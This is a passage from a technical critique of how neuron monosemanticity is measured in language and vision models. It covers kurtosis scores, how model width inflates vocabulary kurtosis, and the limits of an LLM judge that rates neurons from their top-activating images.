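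A more negative bias means that more of the weak features have to coincide before the neuron fires, but it doesn't make the neuron less mixed. If larger models learned more negative biases, kurtosis measured after the nonlinearity would rise for that reason alone. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by measuring kurtosis before the nonlinearity. It could otherwise have affected their results, because the recurring neurons they studied tend to have large negative biases.

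### Features that occur together, and outliers

The mixing formula assumes that features are independent, but real features often aren't. Suppose two features are each present on 1% of inputs, and a neuron responds equally to both. If the features are independent, the neuron scores 47.5, half the score of a neuron that responds to only one of them. If half of each feature's occurrences coincide with the other's, a correlation of about 0.5, the mixed neuron scores 95, the same as the pure one, so mixing no longer lowers the score.

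This can happen even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose a neuron mixes thousands of uncorrelated Gaussian features, all of which vary three times as strongly in 10% of passages (perhaps because those passages are in an unusual format). Within either kind of passage the neuron's activity is Gaussian, but over the whole corpus its excess kurtosis is 5.3, slightly above the score of a pure neuron for a feature present on 10% of inputs. Mixing in more features won't lower the score, because they all vary more strongly in the same passages.

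Outliers cause a more extreme version of the same problem. If a neuron has Gaussian activations over a million tokens and ten of those activations are changed to 50 standard deviations above the mean, its excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 59. Transformers are known to produce a few very large activations, and one suspected cause is Adam, the algorithm usually used to adjust the weights during training. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so the size of its steps depends on the coordinate axes, unlike in plain gradient descent. This may encourage large values on a few axes. The best-known outliers occur in the vector that passes between layers, so their effect on MLP neurons needs to be checked in each model.

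Deleting the largest activations before computing kurtosis can remove the evidence of a rare feature. If a pure neuron responds to a feature found at ten tokens in a million, its high kurtosis comes from those ten tokens. To tell a rare feature from a quirk of training, a researcher has to look at the tokens themselves as well as the activation values.

### What neuroscientists found with the same statistic

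Neuroscientists have measured the kurtosis of brain cells' responses for decades. Their work distinguishes two properties calculated with the same formula and shows how much the score depends on the inputs. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues ran the larger of the relevant experiments, described in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* (2011). They recorded 674 cells in the visual cortex of two macaques, using the same 806 photographs of faces, animals, fruit and other objects for every cell.

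The resulting table of responses has two kinds of kurtosis. The kurtosis of one cell's responses across all the photographs measures that cell's selectivity and corresponds to activation kurtosis. Population sparseness is the kurtosis across all the cells for one photograph, and it is high if a few cells respond far more than the rest. The median was 1.88 for selectivity and 9.61 for sparseness. Much of the gap arose because the cells differed in how widely their responses ranged. Removing the most selective tenth of cells hardly changed population sparseness, while removing the tenth with the widest range of responses cut it sharply. So finding that few of a model's neurons are strongly active on each input would be poor evidence that each neuron is selective.

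A population can have high sparseness even when every input activates the same neurons. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) constructed one artificial population in which each stimulus activated a different random set of cells, and another in which every stimulus activated the same set. Both had a kurtosis of 1.705. In recordings from several areas of monkey cortex, they found that the average correlation between the responses to different stimuli was between 0.59 and 0.98. The usual interpretation of sparseness assumes a correlation of zero.

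Lehky and colleagues (2011) also tested how much a cell's selectivity depends on the choice of photographs. For each cell, they duplicated the responses to 100 of the more effective photographs, and the mean kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. Duplicating 100 responses to ineffective photographs instead raised it to 3.65. The cells and their responses were the same, so this is the frequency effect in real data. The paper calls the changes modest, which is reasonable when comparing selectivity with a much larger population sparseness. But the first change is a 29% drop, and a researcher comparing models of different sizes could easily be looking for a trend of that size.

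Measured kurtosis depends on the number of inputs as well as the mixture. Selectivity rose as Lehky and colleagues (2011) included more photographs, because small samples tend to miss the rare large responses. Population sparseness likewise rises with the number of cells. In the 2021 study, it averaged 2.24 for a population of 66 cells viewing striped patterns and −0.72 for populations of ten, and the difference vanished when the populations were equal in size. The excess kurtosis of n values also cannot exceed roughly n − 5. A neuron for a feature found at one token in a million has a true kurtosis of about a million, but it would most likely never fire in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

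### Other scores computed from activations

Lehky and colleagues (2011) compared kurtosis with three other measures of shape, one based on entropy (how evenly responses spread over possible values) and two based on how much of the time a cell is active. All four put population sparseness above single-cell selectivity, but the size of the gap depended on the measure. After each cell's responses were divided by its mean response, median kurtosis was still about four times higher for populations than for single cells. The entropy score was 0.37 for populations and 0.30 for single cells, and one of the activity scores was 0.36 and 0.29. A fifth measure, based on the contrast between the largest and smallest response, was useless because it was close to its maximum of 1 for every cell.

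Agreement among such measures is weaker support than it looks, because none of them depends on which input produced which response. Lehky, Sejnowski and Desimone (2005), in *Selectivity and sparseness in the responses of striate complex cells*, group kurtosis and entropy together as measures of the overall shape of the response distribution. Shuffling the input positions, as Dravid and colleagues did in one of their null tests, would leave every neuron's activation kurtosis unchanged.

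Some recent scores use information about the inputs. *TopK Language Models* (2025) defines a neuron's semantic entropy, which is low if the tokens with high average activation are similar in meaning. This would distinguish a neuron that fires on twenty synonyms from one that fires on twenty unrelated words, even though their activation kurtosis could be identical. However, the score averages the neuron's activations for each token, so it doesn't reflect whether the neuron responds to a word in only one of its senses.

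*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for interpretable neurons in models of tabular data, starting from a list of labelled concepts. It measures how much information a neuron's activations carry about each concept and converts this into a surprisal, which is larger when the association is less likely to arise by chance. Selectivity for a concept is its surprisal divided by the total over all concepts in the list. Unlike raw kurtosis, the method comes with a null distribution, so a researcher can test whether a score is higher than chance would produce. But the paper warns that shorter lists tend to give higher scores. For example, if a neuron's surprisal is 8 for one concept and 2 for each of four others, its selectivity for the first is 0.5, and dropping two of the others from the list raises it to 0.67.

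Abedsoltan and colleagues scored each neuron by the share of its activation energy that comes from its own cluster. They measured energy separately within each cluster and weighted the clusters equally, so a rare cluster counts as much as a common one, whereas a rare feature counts for little in the isolation score. The table applies both approaches, along with two measures of shape, to four idealised neurons that respond equally strongly to each of their features and have no noise. The activity score, one of those from Lehky and colleagues (2011), is close to 1 for a neuron that is almost always silent.

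| Features the neuron responds to | Activation kurtosis | Activity score | Highest isolation of any feature | Largest energy share, features weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, on 10% of inputs | 5.1 | 0.90 | Infinite | 100% |
| Two, on 10% and 0.1% | 5.1 | 0.90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, each on 0.1% | 497.5 | 0.998 | 1 | 50% |
| 194, each on 0.1% | 5.1 | 0.84 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Three of the four neurons have the same activation kurtosis, although one is pure and another mixes 194 features. The neuron with one common and one rare feature is very well isolated by the variance definition and evenly split by the equal-weight definition, and both descriptions are accurate. The choice of definition depends on whether responding to a rare feature should make a neuron count as less pure. Researchers have to decide that before they can say whether larger models have purer neurons.

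## Kurtosis over the vocabulary and the effect of model width

Dravid and colleagues score neurons in language models by vocabulary kurtosis, which avoids the frequency problem. It is calculated from the model's weights alone, so a neuron doesn't score higher for responding to something rare. However, larger models are usually wider, meaning that their weight vectors have more dimensions, and the extra dimensions can raise a neuron's score even if it favours its tokens no more strongly.

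### From output weights to a score

Vocabulary kurtosis is the kurtosis of the cosines between a neuron's output weights and each token's output vector, calculated with the same formula as activation kurtosis. When the neuron fires, it promotes tokens with positive cosines and suppresses those with negative ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) computed this score for neurons in GPT2, and Dravid and colleagues use the same calculation.

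Each token counts once in the kurtosis, however often it appears in text. The length of the neuron's output vector doesn't affect the score, so a neuron with a weak effect can score as high as one with a strong effect. Suppressed tokens raise the score as much as promoted ones, since the fourth power removes the sign.

### Evidence from known concept neurons

Dravid and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of coherent, monosemantic function, citing *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026). That paper has the most direct evidence for the score, but it uses dot products instead of cosines, so tokens with longer output vectors affect its scores more.

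Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier research had linked to specific concepts in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and compared their vocabulary kurtosis with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

The separation is clear, but it may be partly circular. The concept neurons were already known for having coherent sets of tokens in their vocabulary projections, and a neuron that strongly promotes a small set of tokens will tend to have high vocabulary kurtosis. A neuron that responded to one feature but had little direct effect on particular tokens would probably not have made the list. Disabling the concept neurons impairs the model's ability to produce knowledge about their concepts, which is some independent support, but the neurons could matter for other concepts too.

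The percentiles are also consistent with there being many high-scoring neurons that nobody has identified as pure. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, 1,000 would score above the 90th percentile. Some of these may be concept neurons that the earlier research missed, but the comparison doesn't show how many.

Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked the score as another model, OLMo-2-7B, was trained. The median was near zero before training, rose sharply early on, and then levelled off. The model's width stayed fixed, so it cannot explain the rise. The experiment shows that the score reflects something the model learns, but it doesn't show what score a wider model would get after learning the same amount.

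### Searching for directions with high kurtosis

The paper's main contribution is ROTATE, a method for splitting a neuron's weights into simpler parts. It searches for a direction that has high vocabulary kurtosis but stays close to the neuron's weight vector. It then masks the tokens that contributed most to that direction's score and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

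A search like this would find high-kurtosis directions near almost any vector, including a random one. If a vector is at a right angle to a token's output vector, tilting it 30 degrees towards that output vector gives it a cosine of 0.5 with the token. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore had to show that the channels describe what the neuron does. They tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

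In one test, a language model described each channel and wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated it significantly more than the others did. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 17% to 25% by chance. Of the features from sparse autoencoders, 33% to 49% passed.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed individual channels from neurons' weights. Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on the inputs most aligned with that channel and left its other activations nearly unchanged. To test the output weights, they fed the neuron's output vector into the model and recorded the tokens the model generated. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average,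 with a wide spread.

These results are good evidence that high-kurtosis directions near a neuron's weights often correspond to something the neuron does. But Dravid and colleagues score whole neurons, and Avrahamy and colleagues did not compare high-scoring and low-scoring neurons in their random sample, so they did not test whether higher-scoring neurons were purer.

A neuron's raw weights can also be a poor guide to its channels. For 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the projection of the neuron's original input-side weights. About 97% of these tokens ranked outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, near the middle of the list. When they skipped the search and took the top tokens from the raw weights in batches of 50, only 10% of the resulting descriptions passed the sentence test. These checks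 used input-side weights, so they do not directly test the output-side score that Dravid and colleagues use, but they suggest that a neuron's raw vocabulary projection can miss much of what the neuron does.

### Why width raises the score

Suppose a neuron's output weights have cosine c with the output vectors of k tokens and are unrelated to the rest. In d dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which shrinks as the model gets wider.

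If k is small, the unrelated tokens largely determine the standard deviation of the whole set. Each aligned token is then c√d standard deviations from the mean and contributes c⁴d² to the total. Averaging over a vocabulary of V tokens gives

vocabulary kurtosis ≈ k · c⁴ · d² / V

If the cosine stays the same, doubling the width quadruples the score.

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, and a small and a large model have widths of 768 and 5,120. If a neuron's weight vector has a cosine of 0.5 with one token, 25% of the vector's squared length (the squared cosine) lies along that token's direction at both widths. The token's cosine is about 14 standard deviations from the mean at width 768, which gives a score of about 0.7, and about 36 at width 5,120, which gives a score of about 31.

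The table gives scores for several such neurons. The scores include a small correction, omitted from the short formula, for the effect of the aligned tokens on the standard deviation.

| Neuron's output weights | Share along the aligned tokens | Score at width 768 | Score at width 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly along one token | 100% | 11 | 429 |
| Cosine of 0.5 with one token | 25% | 0.7 | 31 |
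| Cosine of 0.35 with each of two unrelated tokens | 25% | 0.3 | 15 |
| Cosine of 0.1 with one token | 1% | about 0 | 0.05 |

The score ranks neurons sensibly within each column but badly across columns. Within a column, splitting the same share between two tokens halves the score, as the mixing formula for activation kurtosis would suggest. But the two-token mixture in the wide model scores about 20 times as high as the one-token neuron with the same total share in the narrow model. It even scores higher than a narrow-model neuron that points exactly along one token, which is the most selective output possible under this model.

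Two neurons in models of different sizes could isolate the same feature equally well, promote the same token with the same cosine, and still have scores that differ by a factor of 44. This is a problem for the second premise, that neurons with equal isolation get equal scores in models of every size. Equal isolation has to be stipulated separately from equal cosine because isolation concerns the neuron's activity, which its cosine with a token doesn't measure.

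The calculation can also make neurons appear to polarize. Suppose that Rosetta Neurons have a cosine of 0.5 with one token at every model size, and other neurons have a cosine of 0.1. As the width grows from 768 to 5,120, the Rosetta score rises from 0.7 to 31, while the score of the other neurons stays close to zero. The two groups' scores would diverge even though neither group's alignment with the vocabulary had changed. Because width multiplies the scores, the flat scores of the non-Rosetta group don't rule out an effect of width.

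### How much of the trend could width explain?

The answer depends mainly on whether the cosines stay constant, which can't be determined from the reported kurtosis values alone. A wider model might spread a neuron's output over more directions, some unrelated to the vocabulary, which would reduce its cosine with any one token. If the cosine fell in proportion to 1/√d, from 0.5 at a width of 768 to about 0.19 at 5,120, the score would stay about the same. With a smaller fall, the score would still rise. For example, if the cosine halved from 0.5 to 0.25, the share along the token would drop from 25% to about 6%, but the score would rise from 0.7 to 2.0. So a rising score doesn't establish that neurons have become more aligned with their tokens.

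Real token vectors are also not spread evenly in all directions. Related words tend to have similar output vectors, and many tokens may share a common component. The cosines with unrelated tokens may then have a variance above 1/d. The formula should use an effective dimension instead of d, equal to 1 divided by the actual variance of those cosines. If the effective dimension rose only from 200 to 500 while the width rose from 768 to 5,120, the score of the neuron with a cosine of 0.5 would rise about sixfold, from roughly 0.05 to 0.3. This much weaker effect could not produce large scores from a single aligned token. Whether it would matter depends on how the effective dimension changes in the models concerned.

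If cosines stay constant, as the simplest version of the width explanation assumes, the scores of non-Rosetta neurons should rise slightly with width, but in Pythia their mean reportedly falls. For the formula to give a decline, their cosines would have to shrink faster than 1/√d, to less than about 39% of their original value over the assumed range of widths. If they do shrink that quickly, it is less safe to assume that the cosines of Rosetta Neurons stay constant. The two groups might really diverge in how strongly they favour particular tokens, with width exaggerating the gap between their scores.

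If the cosines stay constant, the Rosetta mean should grow roughly with the square of the effective dimension. Slower growth would suggest that the cosines are falling, and faster growth that they are rising or that neurons are aligning with more tokens. Anyone with the model weights can measure the cosines directly or compare trained neurons with random vectors of the same width.

Vocabulary size also affects the score. At the same width, a neuron with a given cosine similarity to one token would score about a fifth as high with Gemma-2's 256,000-token vocabulary as with a vocabulary of 50,304. This matters less for trends within a family whose models share a vocabulary, but it makes absolute scores hard to compare across families.

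### Tokens that distort the score

Some tokens are so rare in the training data that the model hardly learns their vectors. These under-trained tokens are often called glitch tokens, and some have vectors of extreme length. Avrahamy and colleagues found that their search for high-kurtosis directions often settled on glitch tokens, so they excluded the known ones before searching.

The problem is easy to reproduce with dot products. Suppose that 100 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,304 have output vectors ten times as long as the rest, and that all the vectors point in random directions. A random neuron's dot products with these vectors would then be expected to have an excess kurtosis of about 41, even though the neuron favours no meaningful set of tokens.

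Dravid and colleagues use cosines, which removes the effect of vector length but not of direction. If the 100 under-trained tokens all had nearly the same direction, a neuron whose weight vector had a cosine of 0.2 with that direction would score about 1.3 at width 768 and 40 at width 5,120. Only 4% of the vector's squared length would lie along that direction. Looking at the tokens behind a high score would reveal this artefact, and recomputing the score without known glitch tokens would show how much it mattered.

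### Pure neurons with low scores

A neuron can respond to a single feature without promoting a small set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in GPT2 that fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A huge range of words can follow a comma, so there is no obvious reason for this neuron to promote only a few. They also found a neuron that fires in medical text, and this neuron could reasonably make thousands of medical words slightly more likely. Neurons that track a token's position in the text may not promote any particular words.

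Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which looks for parts of a neuron that align with the vocabulary, excludes components that work in other directions, such as those that track position or regulate the model's confidence. A low vocabulary kurtosis does not show whether neurons that work in these other directions respond to one feature or many.

The score can also be low when a neuron affects one coherent group of tokens. Another GPT2 neuron described by Gurnee and colleagues (2024) lowers the probability of the 351 whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. If each number were a single token with its own unrelated output vector, and 25% of the neuron's weight vector were spread evenly over them, the score would be close to zero even at width 5,120. If the number tokens had similar output vectors, the neuron could align with all of them, and a cosine of 0.3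 with each would give a score of about 79. The neuron would suppress the same numbers in both cases, but its score would differ greatly because of how the token vectors are arranged.

### Mixed neurons with high scores

The opposite error, a high score for a neuron with no coherent meaning, can occur because kurtosis doesn't depend on which tokens have high cosines. A neuron that promotes "ride", "riding" and "bike" has the same kurtosis as one that promotes three unrelated words if the cosines have the same distribution. Avrahamy and colleagues describe a Gemma-2-2B neuron whose output channels suppress words about riding, promote words about parents, and suppress words about mechanics. A few large cosines in each group could give this neuron high vocabulary kurtosis even though the combination isn't coherent.

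A neuron's output can also serve two purposes. In Gemma-2 and Llama, each MLP neuron multiplies two signals, one of which can be negative, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Avrahamy and colleagues examined a Gemma-2-2B neuron whose activation is positive for technical text about negation and polarity, such as code with minus signs, where it promotes words such as "positive" and "negative". For phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is negative, which reverses the effect of the output weights, and it promotes words such as "until" and "waiting". Both uses are understandable, but a single score for the output weights combines them.

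### Early layers and the vocabulary

Comparing a neuron directly with the vocabulary makes most sense near the end of a network, just before the model outputs a token. An early neuron adds its output to a vector that many later layers use and change. Its output weights may serve mainly as input to those layers, so their direction need not match any token's output vector.

Avrahamy and colleagues found that vocabulary kurtosis is concentrated in the middle and final layers. In OLMo-2-7B, the middle concentration was strongest around layers 15 to 20. For this reason, they mostly tested the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-2B uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and the output, which makes comparisons with the vocabulary more meaningful in its early layers.

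In Avrahamy and colleagues' wider check, the share of Llama-3.1-8B channels that passed the sentence test was about 50% at layer 4 and 71% at layer 18. In Gemma-2-2B, it stayed between 43% and 47% from layer 2 to layer 24. They conclude that the gains are strongest in middle and later layers, but the Gemma results on this test show little sign of that.

A group's mean score over a whole network can depend as much on which layers its neurons are in as on how pure they are. If 30% of the group were in layers with a mean score of 20 and the rest were in layers with a mean of zero, the group's mean would be 6. If the share were 50% instead, the group's mean would be 10, without any neuron's score changing. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by comparing each neuron with others in the same layer.

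Dravid and colleagues found Rosetta Neurons throughout the network, with no consistent change in depth as models grew. In Pythia-6.9B, Rosetta Neurons were more concentrated in the early layers, which should lower their mean score. A shift towards later layers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole Pythia trend, though differences in depth could still raise or lower individual points on the curve.

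### A few neurons can move the mean

Dravid and colleagues plot the mean vocabulary kurtosis of each group. Because the score can become very large, a few extreme neurons can dominate the mean. If 990 neurons scored 0.5 and ten scored 1,000, the mean would be about 10.5, although 99% of the group scored 0.5.

Greater width makes this worse. Suppose that one Rosetta Neuron in 20 has a cosine of 0.8 with a token and the rest have a cosine of 0.1. Under the assumptions used above, increasing the width from 768 to 5,120 would raise the group's mean kurtosis from about 0.2 to 9.4, while the median stayed close to zero. Nearly all the increase would come from 5% of the neurons, and no neuron's cosine would have changed. Someone who saw only the means could wrongly conclude that Rosetta Neurons in general had become more selective.

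If the mean rises while the median stays flat, the result would still be compatible with the capacity theory, whose worked example has the same pattern. But it would support only the narrower claim that a few Rosetta Neurons become much more selective, not that the typical one does. Avrahamy and colleagues used medians to compare concept neurons with random ones and to track the score during training. Plotting the median and several percentiles for each Pythia model would show whether the increase extends across the Rosetta group or comes from its few most selective neurons.

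## Judging a neuron from its strongest examples

The judged monosemanticity rate, the score for vision models, doesn't use token vectors, so their width and the quirks of rare tokens can't distort it. It also matches the ordinary meaning of "monosemantic" more closely than kurtosis does, because the judge decides whether a single visual feature explains the images that activate a neuron most strongly. But the judge sees only a very small selection of what the neuron responds to, and a different generator produces the images at each model size.

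### How the judge reaches a verdict

The 50,000 generated images include 50 for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Dravid and colleagues record each sampled neuron's activation on every patch of every image. For each neuron, they average the activations over the patches in an image, rank the images by this average, and keep the top 20.

GPT-5.4 then receives a grid of these images, with heatmaps that mark where the neuron fires. The prompt allows the objects to differ as long as the neuron responds to the same texture, shape or colour, and the feature doesn't have to be easy to name. GPT-5.4 answers true or false and adds a short description.

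Each group has 500 verdicts in each model, so if half the neurons passed, the 95% margin of error from sampling would be about four percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance in which neurons were drawn, but not for mistakes the judge makes consistently.

Averaging over patches affects which images the judge sees. Suppose a model divides each image into 196 patches. A neuron that fires at 10 on the four patches containing a small bird has an average of 0.20 for that image. If it fires at only 0.3 on every patch of a grassy field, the average is 0.30, so the field ranks higher. The grid could then be full of grass, even though the neuron's strongest responses by far are to birds.

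The prompt also leaves the cats-and-dogs problem to the judge. A neuron that fires on zebras, awnings and striped shirts should pass, and the heatmaps help the judge see why. But because the prompt allows textures that have no name, a lenient judge could find something in common among almost any 20 images, and the score doesn't depend on how specific the description is.

### What twenty images can hide

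The top 20 images are 0.04% of the total. Suppose a neuron responds to parrots in 500 images and to bicycles in another 500. Its response to parrots averages 10, its response to bicycles averages 7, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The 20 strongest images will almost certainly all show parrots, so the judge could reasonably call the neuron monosemantic. But the neuron's isolation score for parrots is only about 2, because bicycles contribute about half as much variance as parrots do. If the response to bicycles averaged 9 instead, we would expect just over one of the 20 images to show a bicycle.

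A second feature can also go unseen because it is rare. About 120 ImageNet categories are dog breeds, which would give about 6,000 dog images. If a neuron responded equally strongly to dogs and to harmonicas, which have one category and 50 images, the grid would contain only dogs about 85% of the time. The isolation score for dogs would be over 100, so calling this neuron "monosemantic" would be wrong only under the strict, one-feature definition.

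Dravid and colleagues repeated the judging with 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 images. The share of neurons judged monosemantic fell as the number of images grew, as we would expect if smaller sets left out some of a neuron's features. If 10% of a neuron's strongest images belong to a second feature, that feature will be absent from a set of two images 81% of the time, from a set of 20 images 12% of the time, and from a set of 50 images less than 1% of the time. If only 2% of the images belong to the second feature, it will be absent from a set of 20 images 67% of the time.

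The gap between Rosetta Neurons and the others stayed about the same however many images the judge saw, which is good evidence that the two groups differ. It is weaker evidence about model size, because the slope from small models to large ones could still change with the number of images.

Pure neurons can fail too. If only ten of the 50,000 images contain the feature that a neuron responds to, the other ten places in the grid will go to images that produce a slight response, and the judge may reject the neuron. Larger models may well have more neurons for rare features, as the shift towards code and mathematics in language models suggests. If so, this error would lower their Rosetta rate, so it can't explain why the rate rises.

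### The prediction test

Dravid and colleagues tested the judge with a prediction task. They drew five samples of 100 random neurons from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the smallest OpenCLIP model in the comparison. After seeing a neuron's grid, the judge received ten new images in random order, without heatmaps. Five were the neuron's next strongest images, ranked 21st to 25th, and five were chosen at random from the bottom half of the ranking. The judge had to pick the images that would activate the neuron.

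GPT-5.4 classified 79.2% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. On average, it found about 3.5 of the five activating images and wrongly chose about 0.6 of the five inactive ones. So it usually learns something from the grid that carries over to new images, which supports the descriptions it writes.

The test doesn't support the verdicts, however. If a neuron responds equally strongly to parrots and bicycles, its grid will contain about ten of each. The next five images will also show parrots or bicycles, and the inactive images will rarely show either. The judge could therefore get a perfect score whether it had called the neuron monosemantic or polysemantic. Testing the verdict would require neurons whose features are already known, such as mixtures a researcher has planted.

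The inactive images also make the task fairly easy. If a neuron responds only to border collies, a judge who thinks it responds to all dogs will still do well, because few images in the bottom half are likely to show dogs. Images ranked between 26th and 25,000th, which never appear in the test, would better expose a description that is too broad or incomplete. Most of the bicycles that the parrot neuron responds to more weakly would rank between about 500th and 1,000th.

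The test covers only the smallest model, which is its main limitation as evidence about the trend across model sizes. The second premise requires the judge to be equally reliable at every size, and a result from one model can't establish that. Rosetta Neurons are also a minority, so most of the 500 random neurons were probably non-Rosetta, and the judge's accuracy could differ between the two groups.

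### New pictures at every model size

A neuron's top examples can change completely when the inputs change. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a BERT unit that looked like a song-title neuron in only one dataset. In the vision study, the dataset changes whenever the model changes.

Dravid and colleagues use five image generators for the five OpenCLIP models. The images for the three smallest models come from the base, large and huge versions of a generator called Pixel Mean Flow. The images for the fourth come from Sana, which has 1.6 billion parameters, and those for the largest come from Flux.2 Klein, which has 4 billion.

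The variety of the images could affect the verdicts. If a generator draws every parrot in the same pose on the same kind of branch, 20 parrot images will look coherent whether the neuron responds to the beak, the branch or the green background. More varied images would separate these possibilities. Image quality could matter too, since a judge may not recognise what malformed objects have in common.

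Dravid and colleagues' comparison of real and generated images doesn't settle this, because it tested which neurons match between two recognition models, not the judge's verdicts on them. The DINOv2 results are more helpful because all three models were paired with versions of Pixel Mean Flow, and the rate still rose among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others. Switching to a different family of generators therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the three versions may still differ in quality and variety.

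The results for diffusion models add less evidence than they seem to. The Rosetta Neurons in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models have similar rates, and Dravid and colleagues attribute this to the neurons coming from the same matching runs. Matched neurons fire on similar images, so the judge gets much the same images for both groups. If those images led to wrong judgments about one group, they would probably do the same for the other.

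Researchers can judge a diffusion model only on images it generates, but they can use a fixed image set for OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which accept any image.

### When the judge's errors change

Two rates determine how far the share of neurons judged monosemantic is from the true share. Sensitivity is the share of monosemantic neurons that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of polysemantic neurons that it passes.

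observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 30% of neurons are monosemantic at every model size and that the judge's sensitivity is 90%. With a false-positive rate of 20%, the judge would label 41% of neurons monosemantic. If the false-positive rate were 40% in a larger model, it would label 55% monosemantic. The observed rate would rise by 14 points even though the true share had not changed. The prediction test doesn't measure the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate, because it scores choices of images rather than verdicts about whether neurons are monosemantic.

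The vision study's comparison group provides a strong reply to the simplest version of this objection. If the pictures for larger models made the judge more lenient, the pass rate would rise in both groups. The rate instead falls among non-Rosetta neurons, so a drift that pushes both groups' rates in the same direction can't explain why they diverge.

Better pictures could make the judge more accurate, raising sensitivity and lowering the false-positive rate. In a group where most neurons are monosemantic, the gain in sensitivity can outweigh the drop in false positives, so the observed rate rises. In a group where most are polysemantic, the drop in false positives matters more, and the observed rate falls. The table shows both changes for two groups whose true rates stay the same.

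| Change in the judge from the small model to the large one | Rosetta Neurons (true rate 60%) | Other neurons (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient: sensitivity stays at 90%, false positives rise from 20% to 40% | 62% → 70% | 27% → 45% |
| More accurate: sensitivity rises from 70% to 90%, false positives fall from 30% to 10% | 54% → 58% | 34% → 18% |

In the second row, the judge changes in the same way for both groups, but their lines still diverge. The Rosetta rate rises by only four points, so a large rise would require a bigger improvement in sensitivity or a higher true rate. It is unknown whether the judge became more accurate, but the generators get larger along with the models, so the possibility is worth testing.

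The error rates may also differ between the groups. Dravid and colleagues propose that one feature accounts for most of a Rosetta Neuron's activity. If so, the top images may show only that feature and none of the others the neuron responds to, as with the parrots and bicycles. The judge is less likely to mistake neurons that mix many features more evenly for monosemantic ones. If "monosemantic" means responding to exactly one feature, the false-positive rate could therefore be higher among Rosetta Neurons.

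### Lessons from scoring explanations of text

Researchers have used AI models to score explanations of language model features for longer than they have for vision models, and the problems are better documented. Much of this work concerns the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One language model writes an explanation of a feature from its strongest examples, and another uses the explanation to predict where the feature fires, much as GPT-5.4 did for images.

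A high score on such a test need not mean that the explanation is any good. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored evaluations for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In each item, a language model saw a snippet of text with some tokens marked and had to decide whether the marked tokens fitted the explanation. Among snippets that activated the feature, 91.3% had the strongest activation at the exact centre. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating and non-activating snippets.)

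The stored data did not include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the evaluation code, partly by inferring which version was in use. When he instead placed the marks on the non-activating snippets at random, the rule scored 0.880 and was no longer clearly better than the language models. Another rule used only the number of marks, so their placement did not affect its score of 0.969.

The language models showed little sign of relying on the position of the marks. On the few items where the centre rule gave the wrong answer, the models were usually right. Chen also used one scoring model, Jev, to compare the scores of 49 features on the stored snippets and on text without the position cue. The two rankings correlated at 0.73, and a test he had specified in advance did not show that the cue changed the order of the features. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 without the cue, but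 the two sets of text also differed in length and composition.

A change in the average is a problem for claims about model size even if the ranking is sound, because the judged monosemanticity rate is itself an average. Comparing that rate across models requires the test to be equally hard for each.

The prediction test for vision neurons avoids the position cue because Dravid and colleagues shuffled the new images and removed the heatmaps. But they compared the judge only with random guessing. Chen proposes a stricter standard. A scorer must beat every simple rule that ignores the explanation, and it must do much worse when given an explanation of a different feature. Jev met this standard on text without the position cue, and its score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 with the wrong explanations.

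The equivalent control for images would be to show the judge another neuron's grid. Ranking by average activation might favour images with large objects or busy textures for many neurons. If so, the judge could score above 50% with the wrong grid, and only the further improvement with the right grid would reflect what it had learned about the neuron.

Incomplete explanations are a separate problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about one token in 10,000. An explanation that covers only Socrates will look perfect on a small random sample of text, because the sample will probably mention neither Socrates nor Los Angeles. To avoid this, they sort each feature's inputs into low, medium and high activation and ask a language model to rank one example from each group, using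 only the explanation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

One study swapped the high and medium activations in the explanations of 80 artificial features. Its method scored the correct explanation above the swapped one for all 80, whereas methods that check only whether a feature fires did so for at most 22. The prediction test for vision neurons would also miss this kind of error, since it compares only very strong activations with weak ones.

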